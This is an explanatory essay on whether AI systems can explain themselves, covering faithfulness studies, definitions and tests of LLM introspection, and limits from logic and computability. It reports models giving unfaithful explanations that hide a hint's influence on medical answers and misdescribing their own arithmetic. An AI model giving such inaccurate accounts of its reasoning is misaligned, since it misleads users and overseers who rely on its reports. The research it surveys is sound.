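# Can a system explain its own workings? Limits on self-understanding and what they mean for language models that interpret themselves

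## What counts as a system explaining itself

A self-explanation is an account that a system gives of its own states, or of what caused its behaviour. People give such accounts every day, and some computer programs can too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, mentions MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s with a built-in explanation system. Such a program can display the rule it has executed. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain no such list of rules, yet they will explain any answer in fluent prose. Whether that prose describes what happened inside the network is an open question, related to older ones about how well any system, including a person, can know its own workings.

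Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* describes a language model in a medical setting that predicts a patient has acid reflux. When the user asks why, the model might cite burning pain after meals. But suppose the user had already suggested reflux, and the model would have made a different diagnosis from the same symptoms without that suggestion. A true explanation would then be something like, in Li's words, "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer". Citing the pain would be a false explanation, even if the patient has the pain and the diagnosis is right, because the pain did not determine the model's answer.

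Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour. A sincere and plausible explanation that does not come from the real cause is a confabulation, a term borrowed from the study of people.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, set up nearly this situation. They gave 100 exam-style medical questions to three commercial models of 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and added a hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT chose the wrong option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, although all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

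The same team had the models quote the passages supporting each reasoning step, then blanked out those passages one at a time. Only about a tenth of the deletions changed the answer. This second result is weaker evidence, because a case description often contains several signs of the same illness, and a model can lose one and still give the same answer.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares the problem to a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium, and who scores well until a question depends on a subtle heart tracing. In the paper's tests of clinical models, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did.

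### Four questions inside one "why"

A user who asks a model to explain itself may want any of four things, and a different kind of evidence settles each.

| Question | In the diagnosis case | What would check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| State: what state am I in? | Is the user's suggestion active in the computation now? | Reading or changing the network's internal values |
| Cause: what caused this output? | Did the suggestion produce the word "reflux"? | Running the model again without the suggestion |
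| Tendency: how do I usually behave? | Do I generally give way to users' suggestions? | Many cases, with and without suggestions |
| Algorithm: by what procedure do I work? | How do symptoms and suggestions combine into a diagnosis? | Tracing the steps inside the network |

Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example, from a study of how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, nothing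 in training forced the model's explanation to match the method it used.

Models have done better at answering questions about their tendencies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices. The models could then describe this tendency when asked. Such a description could be accurate without explaining why the model took a particular risk.

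A model can learn a habit before it can describe that habit accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, for instance Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Each character had hidden numerical preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences. Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, so the habit was largely in place. But the preferences the model stated when asked correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in the same training run, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

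### Where a true answer would have to come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input. Questions about the model's tendencies may have answers stored in its weights, while questions about its present state concern its activations.

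Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position runs a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the update as a plain sum:

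stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces the next token, which the model appends to the text before the next pass begins.

A language model can use an intermediate step within a single forward pass without writing it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the text, but they found activity representing Texas inside the pass. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". If the model were asked how it reached "Austin",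 it might write that Dallas is in Texas. It could write this because many web pages say so, or because the Texas activity fed into the report. The words would be the same either way, so conversation alone cannot show whether a self-explanation draws on the computation that produced the answer. Visible step-by-step reasoning has the same problem because it is also text produced by forward passes.

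Researchers therefore check such reports with external tools, which measure or change activations directly. Four of them recur in this field:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. Its success shows that the information is present, and leaves open whether the model uses it.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and records whether the output changes, so it tests for causes.
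- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The result is the token the model would favour if it stopped there.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. The rewriting helps because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

These tools are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues built their tracing method on a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So when a self-explanation disagrees with an external tool, either one may be wrong.

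### Competing definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a deliberately lightweight definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied this definition to two outputs of Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had not read anything aloud, and its description probably came from human accounts of writing, so the report did not meet the definition.

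The other output concerned sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model has no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model wrote a plain fact about the size of elephants and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote a surreal line about stampeding hordes and answered "high". Both answers count as introspection by the light definition, because they were correct and the setting had influenced them through the sentences.

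Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a correct report caused by the state it describes is not enough for introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever did cause the report, but few would call that introspection. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, which means that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour.

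Song and colleagues then reran the temperature test on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence. A model judging its own sentence did no better than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither beat guessing. The temperature case therefore has trouble meeting even the light definition's accuracy requirement. Individual correct reports still satisfy that definition, but the models can't produce them reliably.

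Privileged access is always relative to some other observer. Li's observer is another model that has the same training and computing resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. The choice of observer matters because it is much harder for a model to outperform an observer who can question it a thousand times than one who sees a single conversation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria, each of which excludes a different kind of impostor:

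- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may truthfully call itself a transformer merely because training taught it that sentence.
- **Internality.** The causal path must not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that notices its replies have been odd, and infers that somebody has tricked it past its safety training, is reading its own transcript.
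- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as a state of its own before or while it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that push the model towards the word "love". It begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the push supplies the last word. The sentence is true and the cause is internal, yet nothing in the model had recognised the thought before the word came out.

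A correct temperature report meets Lindsey's criteria of accuracy and grounding but fails on internality, because the model reaches its verdict by rereading the elephant sentence. The test from Song and colleagues also rejects the report, but because someone else could have got the same information as easily.

Grounding is easy to lose in practice. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that plain fine-tuning on a reporting task produced reports that did not causally depend on the internal states they described. Altering those states during training reduced the problem.

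Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. In his main method, concept injection, he adds the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Answering "yes" takes one more step than just blurting out the concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this step is enough. They require both privileged access and second-order computation, which is processing that represents the system's own states as states rather than merely using them. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values.

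Their counterexample is a simple alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. If tampering enlarges the vector, the alarm is accurate and has an internal cause, but it does not monitor any state as the system's own. Distinguishing it from a real monitor would require cases where the vector is large without tampering and cases where tampering leaves its size unchanged. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. The condition may therefore be correct by definition but hard to apply.

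How much this matters depends on what the report is for. The alarm is already useful to an engineer who wants a simple warning of tampering, but it is weak evidence that a model is aware of its own states. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that every one of these definitions may admit some mechanism that we would not want to count. As a workable middle position, "introspection" from here on means a report about an internal state that the state itself causes and that the system does not infer from its own visible behaviour.

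### Hits, false alarms and a model that always says yes

Under any definition, testing a model with a yes-or-no question about its internal state requires both trials in which the experimenter alters the model's activations and sham trials, which are identical except that nothing is altered. The hit rate is the share of altered trials on which the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of sham trials on which it does. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which adopts Lindsey's criteria, scores the two kinds of trial separately.

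If a model says "yes" on every one of 100 altered and 100 sham trials, it scores 100 hits and 100 false alarms, so its answers don't distinguish the two kinds of trial. Accuracy alone can hide this. If 90% of the trials are altered, the same model is right 90% of the time.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines both rates into one measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

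d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Equal rates give a d′ of zero. At exactly 100%, z is infinite, so analysts first move both rates slightly toward 50%. The percentages for the two Llama models below come from Singh and colleagues, and the d′ values are calculated from them using the formula.

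| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.3% | 28.5% | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.2% | 11.7% | 0.94 |

The smaller Llama model has almost none of the larger one's ability, even though its hit rate is three quarters as high. The larger model's hit rate also varied widely from one injected concept to another.

The results also depend on what counts as a "yes". In this experiment the models could answer that the researcher had injected a thought, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt, or that nothing had happened. Only the first answer counts as a "yes" in the table. If either report of interference counts, the larger model's rates become 77.8% and 34.0%, and its d′ rises to about 1.2, so it was better at detecting that something had happened than at identifying what it was.

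A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses a graded score, such as the probability the model gives to the word "yes". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that gives "yes" the same probability on every trial scores 0.5. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% on every altered trial and 90% on every sham trial has an AUROC of 1, even if it always answers "yes" and its answers therefore don't distinguish the two kinds of trial.

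## What logic and computability theory rule out

A model that scores at chance on a test of self-report might do better with more training or a different design, but some writers claim that no system, however well designed, can fully explain itself. They usually support this claim with theorems from logic and the theory of computation. Nobody disputes the theorems, but people often apply them to things they do not cover. A two-line program can print its own complete source code, which refutes the most common informal version of the claim, that no system can contain a complete description of itself because the description would have to describe itself, and so on without end.

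### A program that contains its own description

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above.

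The program avoids an endless regress by using the template twice, once as a layout to follow and once as text to copy into the gap. The template describes everything in the program except itself, and the program supplies the missing part by quoting the template. The same trick works in English with this instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes the whole instruction again.

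Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, connect quines to the mathematician John von Neumann's work, begun in the late 1940s, on how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that runs the two in order and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier supplies the new machine's blueprint.

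Kleene's second recursion theorem turns the trick into a general rule. Give every program a number, and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. Let f be any computable procedure that always finishes and that turns one program into another. Then there is a program e for which

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

This means that e and f(e) behave identically on every input. Suppose f turns any program x into a new program that does some job on the text of x. Then f(e) does that job on the text of e, and since e behaves identically, e does the job on its own text. In effect, a programmer can begin any program with the line "obtain my own source code" and then print that code, measure its length or run it in simulation.

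To prove this, define a program d(u) for each number u. Given an input, d(u) runs program u on the number u, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program on the input. Let v be the program that computes f(d(u)) from u, and let e = d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v, which yields f(d(v)). Since e = d(v), this result is f(e), so e then runs program f(e) on its input. As in the quine, v serves as both program and data.

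Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the task of simulating a program for at most T steps. This yields a program that simulates the first T steps of its own behaviour. Without the step limit, the simulation might never finish.

A program can hold its complete description and work with it. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) proves this for any system capable of universal computation, and adds that such a self-representation is "no entitlement to omniscience". Having a program's text does not guarantee knowing what the program will do. For example, a few lines of code can search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop when they find one. Knowing whether the code ever stops requires settling the conjecture, even though anyone can read the code.

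### The contrarian program

Suppose somebody offers a predictor P that takes the source code of any program, always finishes, and returns "yes" or "no" according to whether that program will print "yes". Kleene's theorem allows the following program, C:

1. Obtain C's own source code.
2. Run P on it.
3. If P returned "yes", print "no". If P returned "no", print "yes".

Whatever P returns about C is wrong, so no predictor that always finishes can be right about every program. The argument involves no randomness and holds however sophisticated P is.

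C's behaviour is still completely determined, and anyone can discover it by running C. A second predictor could predict C correctly by running P and reversing its answer, although a new contrarian program built around the second predictor would defeat it. A predictor that may return "don't know" need never be wrong. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that unpredictability seems to depend on the observer, since one observer may be able to perfectly predict a system that another cannot. The contrarian program is a clear example because it defeats only the predictor inside it.

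A small change to C gives the halting problem. P now predicts whether a program will ever stop, and the modified C runs forever if P returns "stops" and stops if P returns "runs forever". Alan Turing proved in this way that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Lloyd (2013), in *Uncomputability and physical law*, points out that many individual cases remain easy. If a program stops when it is run, the question is settled. The hard cases are programs that have not stopped yet.

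Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to almost any question about a program's behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for all programs which ones have it. Suppose D could decide whether a program ever prints the name of a drug. A contrarian program could obtain its own source and run D on it. If D returned "yes", the contrarian would copy the behaviour of a program that never prints a drug name, and if D returned "no", it would copy one that does, so D would be wrong in both cases. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to programs that rewrite themselves and conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program's code is an improvement. They therefore judge only the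 first T steps of behaviour, which makes the question decidable.

### A device cannot infer its own answer

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern programs with unlimited time and memory. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) presents a result that also covers finite systems. He treats observation, prediction and memory as a single kind of process, which he models with an "inference device". The device is a pair of functions, X and Y, defined over all possible histories u of the universe. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question it is asked. Y(u) is its conclusion, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

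The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ equal γ?":

whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. One of the questions is then "Is your answer 'no'?" A correct reply would require Y = −Y, which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies. So no device can infer itself. The proof does not depend on the device's speed or memory, or on the laws of physics. It holds even in a finite, deterministic universe, and even if somebody loads the correct answer into the device beforehand.

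The same question works on a language model. If a user asks "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" and insists on one word, both "yes" and "no" are false. But a person can learn in advance which word the model will write by running a copy of it on that prompt with the same settings and random seed, and the model can correctly report the word in its next message. The model cannot truthfully describe its answer within that same answer, and this limit has little to do with how much it can detect about its own states.

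Outside observers are often better placed than the device, but they face a limit too. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. In his example, someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". They cannot both be right, because Bob's answer has to match Alice's and hers has to be the opposite of his. The theorem still allows one of them to infer the other.

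These limits concern guaranteed correctness, and many of them weaken if a high probability of being correct is enough. Wolpert scores probabilistic inference on a scale where 1 is perfect, and constructs two devices that infer each other with scores arbitrarily close to 1, even though their setups remain compatible in the sense above. A firm limit returns if the setups are also statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, for example, the product of their scores cannot exceed 1/4. Wolpert says in the 2007 paper that the limits, though unavoidable, often do not matter in practice, because people usually want a device to infer particular quantities, not every conceivable one.

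### What it costs to forecast a decision

Giving the contrarian program a time limit removes the halting problem but creates a different obstacle. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) considers deciders that must answer yes or no within T steps, where T depends on the length of the problem and of the decider's own description. Failing to answer by the deadline counts as "no". One can always compute whether such a decider will answer yes by running it until the deadline. Lloyd asks whether a general forecaster could predict the answer in no more time than the decider takes.

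Suppose a forecaster could correctly predict, within T steps, any decision that takes at most T steps. We could then build a decider G that runs the forecaster on G's own description and does the opposite of what it predicts. G would also finish within T steps, ignoring the small amount of time the reversal takes, so the forecaster should be right about G, yet its prediction is wrong by construction. Any fully general forecaster must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. The argument comes from the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which showed that computers can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time. The extra time need not be astronomical, since Lloyd cites their result that a computation of order T² steps is enough to reach the reversed decision.

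Lloyd uses this to explain why people often do not know what they will decide until they have thought the matter through. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes a stronger statement of his, that the decider cannot know her decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision-making process". This is too strong as a claim about every decision. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" takes a while to run, but anyone who reads its code can predict the result immediately. Someone who has ordered the same coffee every morning for ten years can predict tomorrow's order without deliberating. The theorem rules out a forecasting method that is always right, works for all deciders and is never slower than they are, but it permits shortcuts that work for many decisions. Lloyd accepts that successively better forecasters can have ever lower failure rates.

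### Applying the theorems to a language model

A language model with a maximum prompt length and a maximum output length is a finite system that always stops, so neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem applies to it directly. In principle, a person could answer any question about what it would write by trying every prompt up to the maximum length. If the model samples its words at random, the person could record the probabilities.

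The obstacle is cost. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

128,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹⁰⁷

A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of the 10⁵¹⁰⁷ possible prompts. So a claim about how a model behaves on *all* prompts, whether it comes from the model or from an engineer, has to rest on a sample or on some knowledge of the model's structure. Knowing the structure can sometimes establish such a claim with little work. For example, if the operator blocks a certain token at the output step, we know without testing any prompts that the model will never write that token.

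The table applies these points to several questions that someone might put to a model or to its developers.

| Question | Can anyone answer it? |
|---|---|
| What will the model write for this prompt? | Yes, with one run, if the sampling settings and random seed are the same |
| Was the user's suggestion active when the model wrote "reflux"? | No theorem prevents it; the relevant numbers existed during that run |
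| Does the model usually give way to users' suggestions? | Yes, approximately, from a sample of cases |
| Is there any 1,000-token prompt that makes the model recommend a certain drug? | Yes in principle, but exhaustive testing is hopeless |
| Is the model's one-word answer to this question "no"? | An observer can; the model cannot do so in that same word |
| Will an agent with unlimited external memory ever finish its task? | No general method exists, though many cases are easy |

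The last row covers agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools and files. If the files could grow without limit, the halting problem would apply again. Real computers have finite storage, so the practical barrier is again the amount of computation required.

Lloyd's argument concerns methods that work for deciders and problems of every size, so it does not prove that a particular model must be bad at forecasting a particular kind of answer. But it fits how language models work. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model that normally reaches its answer after writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning cannot step through those 2,000 passes inside the one pass that produces a forecast. It has to use a shortcut, such as recognising the type of question. Experiments can measure how well models forecast themselves in practice.

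The contrarian program can defeat a forecast only because it receives the forecast before it acts and can then do the opposite. An explanation of a past answer can't be defeated this way, because once a model has written "reflux", nothing in the later explanation can change the activations behind that word. Wolpert's theorem covers memory as well as prediction, but the quantity the device cannot get right depends on the answer the device is giving. The influence a user's suggestion had on the earlier answer does not depend on the model's present report.

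Another possible objection is that a system disturbs its own state by inspecting it. Svozil finds a strict limit in quantum mechanics, where a measurement must exchange at least one quantum of action, but notes that in classical physics one could argue that the disturbance can be made as small as one likes. Language models run on digital hardware, where reading a stored number leaves it unchanged. Later token positions already read information from earlier ones through attention. Whether a model uses that information to produce a true report is an empirical question that these theorems don't settle.

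### Why Gödel's theorem does not stop a model explaining itself

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models' most valuable abilities are those that no set of human-readable rules can capture. One step in the argument is that models cannot explain themselves. Cheng infers this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Cheng takes to show that "a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within".

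Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. If such a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then there is some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor refute. The theorem limits what the system can prove, but it doesn't rule out the system describing itself, and Gödel's proof depends on such a description. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs so that statements about arithmetic could also serve as statements about the system's own proofs. This let him build a sentence that in effect asserts its own unprovability.

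Cheng's argument would be stronger if it used a related result about truth. Svozil quotes a remark by Gödel that a language cannot contain a complete account of itself, because it cannot define truth for its own sentences. This limits self-description, but it concerns a definition of truth that covers every sentence of a sufficiently rich formal language. A model does not need such a definition to report the influence of a user's suggestion on one diagnosis.

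The theorem also does not match the language models Cheng applies it to, because a model has no list of axioms and can contradict itself from one conversation to the next. A formal system can still describe the model's calculations, since they are ordinary arithmetic on numbers of limited precision. Whenever a program produces a particular output from a particular input, that fact can be proved in the system by writing out the calculation line by line. An explanation of one answer does not make a claim about infinitely many numbers at once, as Gödel's unprovable statements do.

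Cheng also rejects the idea that a larger system could explain a smaller model, arguing that somebody would then have to explain the larger system, but that is a separate task. A doctor can explain how a patient's kidney works without being able to explain how the doctor's own brain works. Cheng claims that people and models working together would fail for the same reason, but the two might explain different parts, or one might explain the other.

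The rest of Cheng's position depends on defining a full explanation as a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs. Such a set may well be impossible to produce, but if so, the model's size is a more likely reason than incompleteness. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations have scientific and safety value, and users normally want explanations of that kind.

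Incompleteness does restrict self-certification, which is close to self-explanation. Zhang and colleagues discuss the "Löbian obstacle", which is that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own soundness. A self-improving program would face this obstacle if it tried to prove that a successor with the same system of reasoning reasons correctly. By analogy, a model that worked strictly within a formal system could not prove in general that everything it proves about itself is true. An auditor would want independent evidence anyway, since an unreliable source can also claim to be reliable.

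### Complete introspection and "quasi-introspection"

Zhang and colleagues use computability theory more carefully. They ask when an AI system could keep improving itself without outside help, and conjecture that this requires introspection in a special sense. Their model starts with the program from Kleene's theorem that simulates itself for T steps. They add an evaluator, which scores the simulated behaviour, and a modifier, which rewrites the code in response. The program then outputs the changed code.

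From this construction they derive four abilities to look for in real systems:

- building a model of one's own computation;
- running that model to predict one's own behaviour;
- comparing the predictions with what actually happens;
- changing one's own operation to reduce the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then review published experiments on language models and find that the models have each ability only in part. Models have some information about the limits of their knowledge. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish names a model recognises from names it doesn't, and altering those features changed how often the model invented facts. Zhang and colleagues rate self-prediction as weak, error detection as unreliable, and self-modification as shallow, with gains that level off after a few rounds. They call this pattern "quasi-introspection", meaning self-knowledge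 that is fragmentary, approximate and domain-specific.

They suggest three reasons for the gap. Researchers have not established that deployed models can read or control all of their own weights. A forward pass has limited depth. A sentence such as "I am uncertain about this answer" may repeat a pattern from human writing without depending on any internal measure of uncertainty.

Their verdict is a judgement about the evidence and the architecture, and they say it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The theorem proves that self-simulating programs exist, but it does not establish whether training produces one inside a neural network.

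They also change the standard during their argument. Their formal construction simulates only a limited number of steps, and they stress that it needs this limit. For transformers, however, they write that true introspection demands unbounded recursion, with a model modelling itself to any depth. Transformers cannot meet that requirement, but neither can any physical computer, and the formal construction does not need unbounded recursion.

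Complete introspection in this sense also differs from introspection defined as a report caused by an internal state. Suppose developers give an agent a file containing the weights of the model that runs it, and a computer large enough to run a copy. The agent could then simulate itself, compare predictions with results and even edit the file. It would come close to the formal ideal. But its knowledge would come from examining a copy, much as an engineer would, and it might still be unable to report anything about its own activations at that moment. Conversely, a model might reliably report one internal state, such as the influence of a user's suggestion, without having access to most of its weights. The absence of complete introspection is therefore weak evidence against any particular report.

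### Limits on self-representation in physical systems

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make the broadest impossibility claim in this literature. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, they argue from physics that no physical system can work out its own observational capabilities, and they conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and every other system.

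They start with a finite system that exchanges information with its environment across a boundary. To extract meaning from what arrives there, the system needs an internal standard of comparison, which they call a quantum reference frame, just as measuring a length requires a metre stick. Their main theorem is that a system cannot determine the size or complete input–output function (the response to every possible input) of the reference frame it is using, or of any other frame in itself or in another system. Adding a supervisory component does not help, because that component faces the same limits when it observes the rest of the system.

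The core of the proof is a counting argument. Building a reference frame takes more parts than the number of bits the frame reads at the boundary, so the frame cannot take in enough information to count its own parts. For classical systems, Fields and colleagues derive the same conclusion from a theorem by Edward Moore about black boxes, which are devices an experimenter can study only by supplying inputs and recording outputs. Moore proved that no finite series of such tests can determine which function an arbitrary black box implements, since the box might always behave differently on the next test.

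They also cite Rice's theorem to argue that even a system that has its own program could not, in general, determine its input–output function. This support is weaker, because Rice's theorem concerns programs that can use unlimited memory, while their systems are finite by definition. For a finite system with a known program, the obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to check every case.

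The main theorem rules out constructing a complete self-model from observation alone, or confirming one by observation. Fields and colleagues say explicitly that systems can still have models of themselves, and that one component can use a model of another to influence it. A quine is compatible with the theorem because it does not learn its source code by watching itself run. Moore's theorem limits outside observers just as much. An engineer who can only feed prompts to a model and read its replies cannot determine its complete function either, but may still learn a great deal about it.

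The step from "incomplete" to "confabulatory" is the weakest part of the paper. An incomplete report can still be true and come from the real cause, in which case it is not a confabulation. A fuel gauge has no representation of the engine or its own wiring, but its reading depends on the fuel in the tank.

Their own example of a neural network shows the gap. They divide it into the network and a controller that switches it between training and ordinary use. No unit in the network has access to the overall architecture or to the function the network computes, so they expect networks to confabulate explanations as people do. But they write that a component that announces each switch would be straightforward to add. Its announcements would be true reports, caused by the internal events they describe. They also note that each unit's activity is available to the units downstream of it, though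 "only for further processing". Their theorem does not prevent that processing from producing a sentence about the earlier activity.

Fields and colleagues conclude that a system can learn a self-model only under supervision from its environment, because it cannot test the self-model by observing itself. For a language model, that supervision would come from developers who measure its activations independently and correct its reports against those measurements.

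## Whether a brain or a network can hold a model of itself

Fields and colleagues asked what a system can learn by observing itself. Decades earlier, the economist Friedrich Hayek had asked whether a mind has enough capacity to hold a full explanation of itself. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he argued that any system that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies, and that a human brain can therefore never fully explain its own operations.

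### Hayek's argument from complexity

Hayek treats perception as classification, in which the nervous system groups incoming impulses by the further impulses they set off. A quality such as redness is a position in this classification. Explaining an event takes the same process further, as the brain classifies many elements together and so forms a model of how they will behave in combination.

He measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a classifier's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. If objects can have or lack each of n properties, a classifier needs 2ⁿ different responses to tell every combination apart, which is 1,048,576 responses for 20 properties. A machine that sorts objects by length is a simpler case. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for each length it distinguishes.

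Hayek also describes a calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that total, and another 499,999,999 pairs that add up to one less. Those two groups alone contain as many additions as the display can count. The machine can perform far more operations than that, so it cannot display how many. Hayek thought the brain had the same limit. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it could not explain itself either. Lewis (2017) confirms that this computational argument remained Hayek's main reason for denying that people could reduce the mind to physics.

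The comparison with a sorting machine is weak because the machine needs many responses to be ready for any object, while a model of one object needs to record only that object's length. Likewise, a system that models itself doesn't have to be able to model every other system of its size. Hayek adds that a complete model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end, but Kleene's theorem shows that a program can contain its own full description without that regress.

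A narrower version of the argument does hold. A system that is using all of its memory has no room for an uncompressed copy of the contents. It can keep a complete record of its changing state only if the record is shorter than the state.

Hayek still allowed for a good deal of self-knowledge. He distinguished a full explanation from an "explanation of the principle", which covers what all cases of a kind have in common. For example, someone can understand how clockwork turns hands at a constant speed without being able to predict where a particular clock's hands will be at noon. Hayek offered his own theory of the mind as an explanation of the principle. He also thought that people could use introspection to understand mental events and to some extent predict them, and that they might one day build a machine that predicts what a brain will do.

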